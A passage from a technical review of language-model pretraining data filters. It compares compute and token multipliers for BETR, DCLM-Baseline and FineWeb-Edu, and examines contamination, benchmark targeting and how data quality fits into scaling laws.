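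Other scores fell, sometimes far below those of a model trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens. Selecting data for PIQA raised the PIQA score from 78.2% to 82.6% but cut TriviaQA from 33.7% to 17.3%. Selecting for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 27.4% to 53.0% but cut LAMBADA from 71.2% to 59.2%. Models trained on five of the ten specialised datasets had lower average scores than the model trained on unfiltered text. Someone who can choose both the filter and the benchmark can therefore get almost any multiplier above 10.

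Targeting all ten benchmarks at once removes most of these losses on those ten, but not on other tasks. The team evaluated the 1.4-trillion-token models on 39 other tasks, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles and law-school admission questions.

| Training text, from DCLM-RefinedWeb | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on 39 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
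| BETR aimed at the 39 tasks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The dataset with the largest multiplier on the ten benchmarks scored about the same as unfiltered text on the other 39 tasks, so its multiplier there is about 1. On symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, it scored 20.8%, compared with 22.5% for unfiltered text. The same method did better on Nemotron-CC, where it beat unfiltered text on the 39 tasks by 3.5 points but trailed DCLM's filter by 1.9.

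The comparison favors the other two filters, because only BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks was tested on unfamiliar tasks. One of the other two targeted the 39 tasks directly. Li and colleagues developed the other, DCLM-Baseline, using the DCLM test suite, which is where the 39 tasks come from.

The filters compared here keep largely different pages, which suggests that text has no single underlying quality. The three filters in the table share only 19% of their selections. DCLM-Baseline and the BETR version aimed at the 39 tasks produced nearly identical scores, even though their selections agree on just 32% of documents.

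### What an educational filter gives up

FineWeb-Edu shows the same trade-off without an explicit target. Penedo and colleagues had to balance MMLU against HellaSwag when they chose how strictly to filter. They also measured how well the resulting models predict different kinds of text, using perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change in loss |
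|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −0.32 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −0.25 |
| C4 web pages | 12.7 | 15.6 | +0.21 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +0.33 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | +0.85 |

The last column is calculated from the perplexities. These differences are large under the Chinchilla formula, which gives a 1.71-billion-parameter model a remaining data penalty of only 0.12 after 350 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model's loss on C4 is 0.21 higher than the FineWeb model's, and by that formula, training on about a tenth as many FineWeb tokens, or slightly fewer, would give the same loss. On arXiv papers, FineWeb-Edu's advantage is larger than the whole data penalty, so no amount of FineWeb would match it. The formula describes different text, so both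 results are very rough, but the multiplier for this one dataset clearly ranges from far below 1 to far above 10.

Penedo and colleagues did not remove overlap between the training and test text. FineWeb is more likely than FineWeb-Edu to contain pages from the general web sources, which may exaggerate its lead on them. But overlap can hardly explain why FineWeb-Edu does worse on Wikipedia articles about entertainment and better on those about mathematics. That difference matches the school subjects its classifier favours.

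### FineWeb-Edu against DCLM-Baseline

Two teams have compared these datasets on MMLU, and each found that models trained on its own dataset scored higher. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model from Hugging Face, which made FineWeb-Edu. Before choosing a data mixture, the team trained identical models on each dataset, as Li and colleagues had done with larger models.

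| | Hugging Face | DCLM team |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.7 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 350 billion | 276 billion |
| How the model answers | Probability of each full answer | Probability of each answer's letter |
| FineWeb-Edu on MMLU | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline on MMLU | 35.5% | 50.8% |

The comparisons differ in both model size and answer format, and their token counts are similar enough to matter less. Li and colleagues separated the effect of format from that of size by scoring the same models in both formats. For models of about 7 billion parameters, DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb-Edu by close to 10 points when the models chose a letter. The two datasets performed about equally when the evaluation software compared the probabilities of the full answers, as Hugging Face's does. The answer format therefore accounts for most of the disagreement.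 FineWeb-Edu's remaining lead of two points at the smaller size could come from model size, the training recipe or chance.

Neither format is clearly better. To choose a letter, a model must know the answer and match it to the right label, and small models usually fail at the matching. All the 1-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues tested scored about 25% this way, the same as guessing. Comparing full answers works for small models but shrinks the differences between strong ones. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43% and 44% on full answers, although their letter scores ranged from 56% to 62%. Equal scores on full answers could hide a difference in knowledge. But DCLM-Baseline may instead teach the letter format sooner, because its classifier learned from questions with answers, though neither team tested this.

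Changing a benchmark's answer format can move the multiplier from above 1 to below 1. When MMLU answers were letters, 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline gave a higher score than 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu (38.3% versus 37.3%), so DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over FineWeb-Edu was more than 2. With full answers, the multiplier was below 1, though that comparison also used a smaller model.

Hugging Face's other results depend on the test too. FineWeb-Edu led on ARC and OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, while DCLM-Baseline led on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Across all six scores, FineWeb-Edu averaged 51.6% and DCLM-Baseline averaged 51.5%. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute the split to FineWeb-Edu's educational content and DCLM-Baseline's more varied, conversational style. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline averaged 52.0%.

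### Do multipliers only measure resemblance to the test?

A sceptic could argue that filtered text is no better than other text and only resembles the benchmarks more closely. BETR selects for this resemblance by design. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found evidence that ordinary quality classifiers do something similar unintentionally.

Filtering with a quality classifier can raise a model's benchmark accuracy but make the model worse at predicting the reference set, the good documents the classifier learned from. This conflicts with the usual assumption that the classifier selects pages similar to the reference set, since training on such pages should help a model predict it. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on selections of varying strictness, using five different reference sets. Stricter selection generally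 raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, the loss on the reference documents fell at first and then rose as selection became stricter, in some cases ending up higher than with no filtering. In those cases, the same text would have a multiplier above 1 on ARC-Easy and below 1 on the reference documents.

The explanation lies in how the classifier ranks pages. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page x is

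s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the page in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability in the web pool. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. A page can therefore rank high because it is unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not typical of the reference set. Strict selection favours pages resembling the least web-like part of the reference set. When the researchers divided one reference set into tenths by score, stricter selection steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring tenth and sharply raised it on the lowest. The highest-scoring documents were also the closest to ARC-Easy questions in an embedding model's numerical representation.

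Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a stricter test of quality. If one text is cleaner than another, training on the clean text should give better predictions even on the dirty text, because a model learns more easily from clean text. Mixtures of clean and artificially corrupted documents in varying proportions passed this test, but the classifier's selections did not. The researchers concluded that the classifier's scores track similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

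Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and ran them through FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, accepting pages it would otherwise have excluded. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 web pages and compared their judgments with those of several filters. AskLLM agreed most with the human judges but selected worse training text than several fastText classifiers.

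The best reply to the sceptic is that the multiplier can be high even on benchmarks that were not used to select the data. The version of BETR that targeted 39 other benchmarks had a multiplier of 13.5 on ARC-Easy and 7.9 on MMLU, compared with 5.7 on MMLU for the version that targeted it directly. Variety seems to matter, because scores on the ten unseen benchmarks stayed flat as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved with more targets. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia did no better than using unfiltered text.

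Training data therefore doesn't have to resemble a particular test to have a large multiplier on it. It is harder to rule out that the data must resemble exams in general, because the 39 benchmarks include many question sets like MMLU and ARC. The gains carried over to unseen exams but not to PIQA or HellaSwag, where this version of BETR did worse than unfiltered text. This is the expected pattern if selection speeds up the learning of school knowledge, which is useful but much narrower than language ability as a whole.

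### Leaked questions

Leaked test questions could also inflate a multiplier. Developers have checked filtered web text for this in several ways, and the gains have survived.

- Removing text that overlapped with HellaSwag from DCLM-Baseline did not lower the score on that test, which went from 77.9% to 78.4%. MMLU gave a similar result.
- Building BETR's selection from the actual test questions, rather than from practice questions, changed the average by only 0.1 points, from 62.3% to 62.4%.
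- *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* removed the test questions that overlapped with the training text. Its filter's lead over random selection from DCLM, in a model with 3.3 billion parameters, went from 3.11 to 3.16 points. On FineWeb-Edu, it went from 2.05 to 2.10. The paper also cleaned the training pool, repeated the selection and retrained the models, and still found a gain.

Most of these checks search for matching words, so they miss reworded questions. A language model had rewritten much of Nemotron-CC, so the BETR paper did not decontaminate it. The paper did decontaminate DCLM-RefinedWeb, and BETR's average multiplier was 4.7 on both pools. On ARC-Easy, the multiplier was higher on the decontaminated pool.

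Filtering may also increase the share of documents that contain leaked benchmark questions. Li and colleagues flagged 0.007% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline and 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu for possible overlap with MMLU, compared with 0.001% in Dolma, a less selective dataset. They consider these rates roughly similar, although the first two are seven and nine times the third. Many of the matches are false alarms, which are probably more common on educational pages.

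Overlap this rare is unlikely to explain gains of many points. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes an experiment in which the developers deliberately added benchmark questions, including test questions, to the last 100 billion tokens of training. Benchmark data had to make up 16% of the mix before their 8-billion-parameter model matched Qwen-2-7B, a strong model of similar size, overall. Leaks earlier in training could have a larger effect, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

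The same experiment supports the concern about exams in general. The model's score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that the developers had left out of the mix, rose from about 39% to 56%. Scores on three other tests outside the mix changed by less than two points. Practising on one set of exams can therefore raise the score on another, even when none of its questions have leaked, without much changing other abilities.

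### What averaging hides

The BETR team averaged the ten accuracies before comparing compute, so its headline multipliers give some benchmarks more weight than others. If each score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the multiplier for the average score is a geometric mean of the separate multipliers, weighted by the number of points each benchmark gains when compute doubles. Benchmarks on which models improve quickly therefore count for more, whether or not they matter more to users.

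Averaging the same results in other ways gives different answers, as the table shows for the multipliers on DCLM-RefinedWeb. Only the first column is published, and the others are calculated from the benchmark figures above.

| Filter | From the average score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
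| BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 4.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because a few large ratios dominate it. It also shows a net gain when efficiency doubles on one benchmark and halves on another, since the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The geometric mean avoids this problem and stays close to the published figures. For DCLM-Baseline, the median is lower than either mean because six of the ten benchmarks have multipliers below 2.

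The last column is the relevant one for a developer who must match the unfiltered model on every test. With DCLM-Baseline, that developer saves no compute, because the filter does not help on PIQA, while a developer who cares only about school science saves about 90%. The published multiplier of 2.6 overstates the saving for the first developer and understates it for the second.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more than the type of average. In the 1.4-trillion-token runs, DCLM-Baseline averaged 1.5 points higher than unfiltered text, and nearly all of this lead came from MMLU and the two ARC tests. On the other seven benchmarks, gains and losses almost cancelled out, leaving an average improvement of about 0.03 points.

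## Can quality be written into a scaling law as a multiplier on tokens?

Several teams have tried to include data quality in the scaling law by replacing the token count D with k × D, where k is a fixed number for each dataset. This works well for filtered translation data. The case for it is much weaker for web text, because better text seems to change other parts of the formula too, which would make k depend on the length of the training run.

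A fixed k requires the two datasets to have the same loss floor E, data exponent β and size penalty A/N^α, because replacing D with k × D in the Chinchilla formula only divides B, the numerator of the data term, by k^β.

### Filtered translation data

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested filters on English-to-German translation. They started with about 750 million sentence pairs from the web. One filter, Bicleaner, kept some 300 million of them, and another, contrastive data selection, kept half. They then trained the same model on increasing amounts of each dataset, from 1 million to 256 million pairs, and fitted the losses with

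L(D) = a × (1/D + C)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a sets the height of the curve, p is the exponent and C reflects the model's limited size. A single exponent, 0.278, fitted all three datasets. When text is scarce, C hardly matters, and the multiplier is (a_baseline / a_filtered)^(1/p). The published constants give a multiplier of 1.8 for Bicleaner and 1.5 for contrastive selection.

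The same fits give a second estimate of k as a check. If each filtered pair counts as k unfiltered ones, C must also be k times as large for the filtered data, because substituting k × D for D turns the formula into a × k^(−p) × (1/D + k × C)^p. The fitted C is 1.9 times as large for Bicleaner and 1.6 times as large for contrastive selection. The two estimates of k nearly agree, which is good evidence for a constant multiplier, though only at one model size.

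The multiplier fails this check for artificial errors. When Bansal and colleagues corrupted clean data by altering characters, deleting words and shuffling sentence pairs, the exponent stayed the same, but the models levelled off at a higher loss. A single k can't describe this damage, because extra text doesn't repair it. For errors in the German sentences, the multiplier for clean text is 3.2 when calculated from a and 0.2 when calculated from C.

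Machine-written text also changed the exponent. When the team had models translate German sentences back into English to create new training pairs, the exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. According to the fitted constants, 2 million ordinary pairs give a lower loss than any number of pairs from the largest of these models.

### Effective tokens from compressibility

Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, proposed a formula that needs no training run on the dataset being judged:

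D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

D_q is the number of effective tokens. Diversity is the text's gzip-compressed size divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. Syntheticity is the inverse of the perplexity that Llama 2 7B chat assigns to the text, so text the model predicts easily scores high.

The team, based at Meta, trained over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from RefinedWeb and was either sampled at random, selected to resemble eight reasoning tests, or paraphrased by a language model. The team put D_q into a Chinchilla-style formula and fitted it to average accuracy on those eight tests. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.83, but the team measured this on the same runs it used to fit the formula. The appendix gives an R² of 0.45, so the formula accounts for less than half of the variation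 in accuracy.

The fitted value of c₁, −12.8, is odd because it makes less diverse text worth more. The formula implies that a file repeating one sentence over and over, which compresses to almost nothing, would be worth over 100 times as much per token as random web text. The selected and paraphrased texts were the most repetitive in the experiment, and the team had chosen the selected text to match the tests. Gains that the formula attributes to repetitiveness may therefore have come from resemblance to the tests. Syntheticity matters little, changing D_q by at most 7% across these datasets.

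The multipliers are also unstable. When the constants are applied to the published diversity scores, a token from the full random dataset is worth 3.6 tokens from a random 90% sample of it, although the two should be almost identical in quality. A token of selected and paraphrased text is worth 2.9 tokens of random text when the full datasets are compared, and 10.2 when the 90% samples are compared.

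The models were also trained on the same data about 10 to 48 times, so c₁ and c₂ may partly measure how well a text keeps its value when repeated. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) accounts for that loss of value separately, for models that link images and text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*. Using over 400 models, they found that redundant text makes returns diminish faster, and proposed a separate scaling law for such cases.

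### A quality score between 0 and 1

Subramanyam and colleagues start from statistics. If a fraction η of yes-or-no labels is wrong, correcting for the errors makes each example less informative, and D noisy examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With 10% of the labels wrong, that is a loss of 36%. The team assumes that poor text shrinks a dataset in a similar way, by a power of its quality score Q, and arrives at

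L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

The paper's main text gives the number of effective tokens as D × Q^γ, but the equation implies D × Q^(γ/β), because the Chinchilla formula raises that number to the power β. A proof in the appendix avoids the problem by redefining γ as β times the original exponent.

For language modelling, the fitted γ and β are both 0.40, so γ/β is 1 and effective tokens fall in direct proportion to Q. The paper instead concludes that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality, because γ is below 1. That conclusion does hold in its translation experiment, where γ/β is about 0.7.

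The team tested the language-modelling formula with a small eight-layer model and three amounts of text from C4. To lower the quality, they replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones. Q is the share of documents they left unchanged, so an effective count of D × Q means that a corrupted document adds no tokens.

The published losses fit that rule at 100 million and 1 billion tokens, but not at 10 billion. Each loss in the table below is an average of three runs. The multipliers are calculated from a curve through the three clean losses and do not appear in the paper.

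| Training tokens | Loss, clean text | Loss, half the documents corrupted | Multiplier of clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 2.9 |

The figure of 2.9 depends on the curve, but even a straight line between the last two clean losses, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, gives 2.3. The fitted law predicts a gap of 0.05 at 10 billion tokens, but the actual gap is 0.09. As in the translation experiments, the damage from random errors seems to fade more slowly than a multiplier on tokens requires. The other half of the law is untested because each task used only one model size.

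The meaning of Q outside the experiment is also unclear. The paper defines it as the share of uncorrupted tokens, but in the experiment it is the share of uncorrupted documents. A dataset labelled 0.5 has about a quarter of its tokens replaced, so its quality by the paper's definition is about 0.75. Relabelling by tokens would raise the exponent γ/β from 1 to 2.4 without changing any result. For real data, Subramanyam and colleagues suggest using a weighted sum of measured defects, with the weights based on judgment or trial training runs.

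Random tokens don't represent bad web pages well. Advertisements are fluent and often easy to predict, and a model that reads many of them gets better at predicting them. Filters mostly choose between kinds of fluent text, and which kind helps depends on the test. The quality scale also has no natural maximum. The experiment assigns C4 the maximum quality of 1, but mixing rewritten text into C4 gave a multiplier of 3 in experiments by Maini and colleagues.

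### What QualityPajama found

The largest test of how data quality affects scaling laws comes from Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta. They made 23 datasets, together called QualityPajama, from the same minimally processed Common Crawl text. They made fourteen with filters, such as removing offensive or duplicate pages or sorting pages by sentence length. The other nine contained different shares of machine-written text. The team trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters, never repeating a page, and fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each dataset. They measured loss on outside text, mainly from the Pile.

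All five constants changed, including both exponents, whereas only B would change if quality only multiplied tokens. The fitted curves also crossed, so the dataset with the lowest loss in small runs was often not the one with the lowest predicted loss in large runs.

Suppose that two datasets have the same floor and size penalty but different data exponents. The baseline has constants B₁ and β₁, and the curated dataset has B₂ and β₂. The multiplier k must satisfy

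B₁ / (k × D)^β₁ = B₂ / D^β₂

and solving for k gives

k(D) = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β₁) × D^(β₂/β₁ − 1)

If the curated dataset has the smaller exponent, k falls as training gets longer.

For example, let B₁ = 400, β₁ = 0.28, B₂ = 300 and β₂ = 0.27. The multiplier is then 1.23 at 10 billion tokens, 1.04 at 1 trillion and 0.96 at 10 trillion. The curated dataset loses its lead at about 3 trillion tokens because the exponents differ by 0.01. Different fits to the same original Chinchilla runs have disagreed about the exponent by far more than that.

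It is doubtful that QualityPajama measured its exponents well enough. In its figure on deduplication, removing exact duplicates lowers the data exponent from 0.171 to 0.156, which would make k fall by 18% with every tenfold increase in tokens. In an appendix table, the same step raises the exponent from 0.195 to 0.209, which would make k grow by 19%. The two sets of values may come from different test texts. When the filtered datasets were ranked by data exponent, the rankings from different test texts had an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the datasets with machine-written text.

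B and β also rose and fell together across the filtered datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Ardalani and colleagues see a real trade-off, in which filters that improve the exponent worsen the coefficient. But fitting a power law to a limited range of data produces the same pattern, because a higher B can offset a higher β within that range.

The paper's best argument that the changes are real comes from a second round of fitting. In the standard fits, 59% of the combinations of training and test text had a floor below 0.1, which is implausibly low for natural language. The team therefore pulled each floor towards a value estimated from word frequencies, which cut that share to 3%. The filters still had visibly different exponents and coefficients, which supports the general claim that filters change more than B. However, the second fit doesn't make numbers that depend on the original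 floors any more reliable.

### The hundredfold gain from removing duplicates

One of those numbers is the paper's most striking result, that removing exact duplicates cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 while removing only 17% of the text. Looser deduplication, which also removes near-copies, supposedly cuts it by a factor of 300. But the paper also says that the looser version needs a tenth of the compute that exact deduplication does, which would put the gain from exact deduplication at a factor of 30, not 100.

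The factor comes from curves extended far beyond the data. The largest run on filtered text used about 2 × 10^21 operations, but the plotted curves continue to 10^35. The fitted curve for text with duplicates has a floor of 0.50, and the one for text without exact duplicates has a floor of 0.05. Once the second curve falls below 0.50, no amount of compute would let the model trained on duplicates match it.

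The table shows how much the result depends on these floors. The middle column uses the printed constants, and the last column uses the same constants but assumes equal floors. The values are rough because the paper rounds its exponents.

| Compute of the run without duplicates (operations) | Compute multiplier, printed floors | Compute multiplier, equal floors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21, the largest run on filtered text | 13 | 5 |
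| 4 × 10^25, about that of Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | 2 |
| 10^27 | 120 | 1.4 |
| 10^29 | 11,000 | 0.9 |
| 5 × 10^30 | No amount is enough | 0.6 |

The gain rises without limit with the printed floors, but shrinks and eventually becomes a loss if the floors are set equal. Refitting the curves with a shared floor would also change the other constants, so the last column is no better as a forecast.

Even the 13 in the first row is suspect. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, the printed constants predict a loss of 7.7 with duplicates and 4.6 without, while the corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 2.3. The difference in test texts is hardly enough to explain a loss of 7.7, so the fits or the printed constants are probably wrong.

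A simple calculation also gives reason to doubt such a large gain. If duplicates taught a model nothing, the remaining 83% of the text would be as useful as the full set, and the multiplier would be 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2. A multiplier of 100 would require duplicates to be enormously harmful. Measured gains are far smaller, even for much more drastic filtering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports average compute multipliers of 2.6 to 4.7, within the range of the actual runs, for filters that discarded 90% of a web pool.

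### Multiplying the reducible loss instead

Quality may fit better elsewhere in the formula. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and a dataset made entirely of code. They paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different training text, and found that the losses followed

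L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the two datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. The reducible loss is the amount by which a loss exceeds its floor, which a larger model or more text can remove. The relation held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found relations of the same form across model architectures and tokenizers, though the fit was sometimes poor at high losses.

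The number κ is the ratio of the two datasets' scaling exponents. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes came from comparing code with ordinary text. K varied much more, from 0.55 to 1.72. The narrow range of κ makes the exponents in QualityPajama look less credible, because some filtered versions of the same web crawl have exponents there that differ by about a third. The comparison isn't exact, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured each model's loss on its own kind of training text. When they used the same test questions for both models, a similar relation held, but with more noise.

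If κ is 1, better text multiplies the whole reducible loss by K. This lowers A and B by the same proportion, as if both the model and the dataset had grown, whereas a multiplier on tokens lowers only B. The results for benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) and DCLM-Baseline can help decide between these two accounts.

Multiplying the whole reducible loss leaves the best number of tokens per parameter unchanged. This is consistent with BETR, which found about the same ratio for every dataset. A multiplier on tokens would have lowered the ratio for curated text. QualityPajama's results fit neither idea, since its best ratios differ by a factor of up to 182 at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but those ratios come from the same doubtful fits.

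The gap between token and compute multipliers supports the same conclusion. Suppose that quality multiplies the reducible loss by K, that both exponents equal β, and that the baseline starts at its best model size, where limited model size and limited text add equally to the loss. A developer who can adjust both model size and tokens then needs K^(−2/β) times as much compute to match the curated text. If the developer can only add tokens, the match takes (2K − 1)^(−1/β) times as many tokens, which is always a larger factor.

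With β at 0.36, BETR's compute multiplier of 4.7 corresponds to a K of 0.76 and predicts a token multiplier of 6.4. The estimates from the 7-billion-parameter runs were 6.3 to 8.8. For DCLM-Baseline, the compute multiplier of 2.6 predicts a token multiplier of 2.9, which is below the estimates of 3.9 to 4.8. In both cases the token multiplier is larger than the compute multiplier, as predicted, whereas the two would be equal if quality acted purely as a multiplier on tokens.

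Like the others, this version has the weakness of needing the loss floors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the floors fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that errors in those estimates cause many of the poor fits. They think the same errors would be the likely cause if their predictions failed beyond the 20-fold range they tested.

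## Does the multiplier hold as models and training runs grow?

Small training runs usually show which of two datasets is better, but not how large its advantage will be at a larger scale. In the longest controlled comparisons, filtered text's lead in points shrank by more than half as training grew from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, but a constant multiplier would produce about the same decline. Strict filters seem to lose their advantage over looser ones as models grow, though those comparisons used thousands of times less compute than the largest training runs.

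### Do small runs pick the right dataset?

Li and colleagues tested ten ways of curating text at several of DCLM's scales and compared the Core scores with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.838 for models with 412 million parameters, which took about 1/285 of the compute. It was 0.956 for models with 1.4 billion parameters (1/24 of the compute) and 0.982 for models with 2.8 billion (1/6). These figures are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, although the paper calls them rank correlations. Ten methods is a small sample, and a high correlation may come mainly from the difference between very good methods and very bad ones.

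In a larger test, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starts per combination. The datasets included C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and many variants with different filters. Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, which comes to 100 billion tokens for the largest. The paper then compared all 300 possible pairs of datasets by their average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 150-million-parameter models favored the same dataset as the 1-billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly a fiftieth of the compute.

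Some of the wrong choices were probably near-ties. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some datasets, so two 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data can differ by several points on a single task. Other wrong choices were real reversals, in which one dataset's curve overtakes another's as models grow, as also happened with the fitted curves for QualityPajama. Magnusson and colleagues say the two causes are difficult to tell apart. They take the 80% as a sign that reversals are fairly rare, but also report that the curves they observed crossed frequently.

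How reliably small runs rank datasets depends on the benchmark. ARC-Easy gave consistent rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used, while HellaSwag needed far more. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly better than guessing until the test models were nearly as large as the target. On several benchmarks, it helped to score models by the probability they assign to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the rate of correct choices between datasets from near chance to 80%, because small models solve almost none of the problems but still differ in the probability they assign to correct solutions.

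Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several small scales and extending it to the largest. None was better for choosing between datasets than ranking them at one scale with the same compute. This is discouraging for extrapolating a multiplier, which requires estimating the distance between two curves and not just which one is higher.

Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal datasets also does little harm, so *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) measures "regret" as well as rank correlation. Regret is the gap in performance between the best available dataset and the one a team would choose if it tested only the few that ranked highest with a small model. The paper covers 23 datasets and tunes the larger model's training settings for each one, because using the same settings throughout could favour whichever dataset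 happens to suit them.

### The same order with half the lead

Even a perfect correlation between results at small and large scale would not show that the multiplier holds, because Pearson's r does not change when every gap between datasets shrinks by the same factor. If every filter's lead over unfiltered text were nine tenths smaller at the larger scale, the correlation would still be 1.

This happens to a lesser degree in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the study that introduced benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It trained 7-billion-parameter models on five versions of Nemotron-CC, first for 140 billion tokens and then for 1.4 trillion. The five versions ranked in the same order by average score both times, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98. But every filter's lead over unfiltered text shrank by 38% to 63%.

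The study did the same with four versions of DCLM-RefinedWeb. The short and long runs used the same pool, filters, model size and ten benchmarks, so the leads are directly comparable. The last column is explained below.

| Pool | Filter | Lead at 140 billion tokens (points) | Lead at 1.4 trillion | Lead expected from a constant multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
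| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 4.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC's own selection | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM's filter | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

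As with gaps in loss, a shrinking lead in points need not mean a shrinking multiplier. Suppose that the unfiltered score approaches a ceiling S as training gets longer:

score = S − c / D^β

If each filtered token counts as k unfiltered ones, the filtered score is S − c / (k × D)^β, and its lead is

lead = (c / D^β) × (1 − k^(−β))

Only the first factor depends on the length of training, so training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the lead by 10^(−β), whatever the value of k. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, β = 0.366, the lead shrinks to 0.43 times its previous size, which gives the last column of the table.

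The seven leads combined fell from 28.9 points to 12.5, or 43% of their earlier size. The close match with the predicted figure is partly luck, since the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 would have given 52%. But the shrinking leads are not evidence that the multipliers fell.

These results are not good evidence that the multipliers stayed constant either. By the same formula, DCLM-Baseline's token multiplier over unfiltered text fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while BETR's, when targeted at the ten benchmarks, rose from 6.3 to about 11. Neither change is clearly real, because random variation between runs gives the difference between actual and expected leads a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and the largest such difference in the table is 0.7. MMLU also distorts the comparison on DCLM-RefinedWeb. It accounted for half of DCLM-Baseline's five-point lead in the short runs, when the unfiltered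 model still scored close to chance on it, and the formula does not describe a score that has not started rising.

A dataset's lead can also grow with longer training. In the DCLM experiments, DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb-Edu on Core by 5.4 points after 138 billion tokens and by 7.0 points after 276 billion. A constant multiplier would have reduced the lead to about 4.2 points, though part of the observed increase may be chance.

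### The best share to keep grows with compute

Filter strictness gives a clearer reason to expect some multipliers to change. In 2024, before BETR, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* argued that strictness should depend on the compute budget, and criticised earlier work for choosing cut-offs without regard to compute. It studied models that link images and text, and its experiments repeated data, which puts strict filters at a disadvantage in long runs. The BETR study later found a similar pattern in language models trained without repeating any pages.

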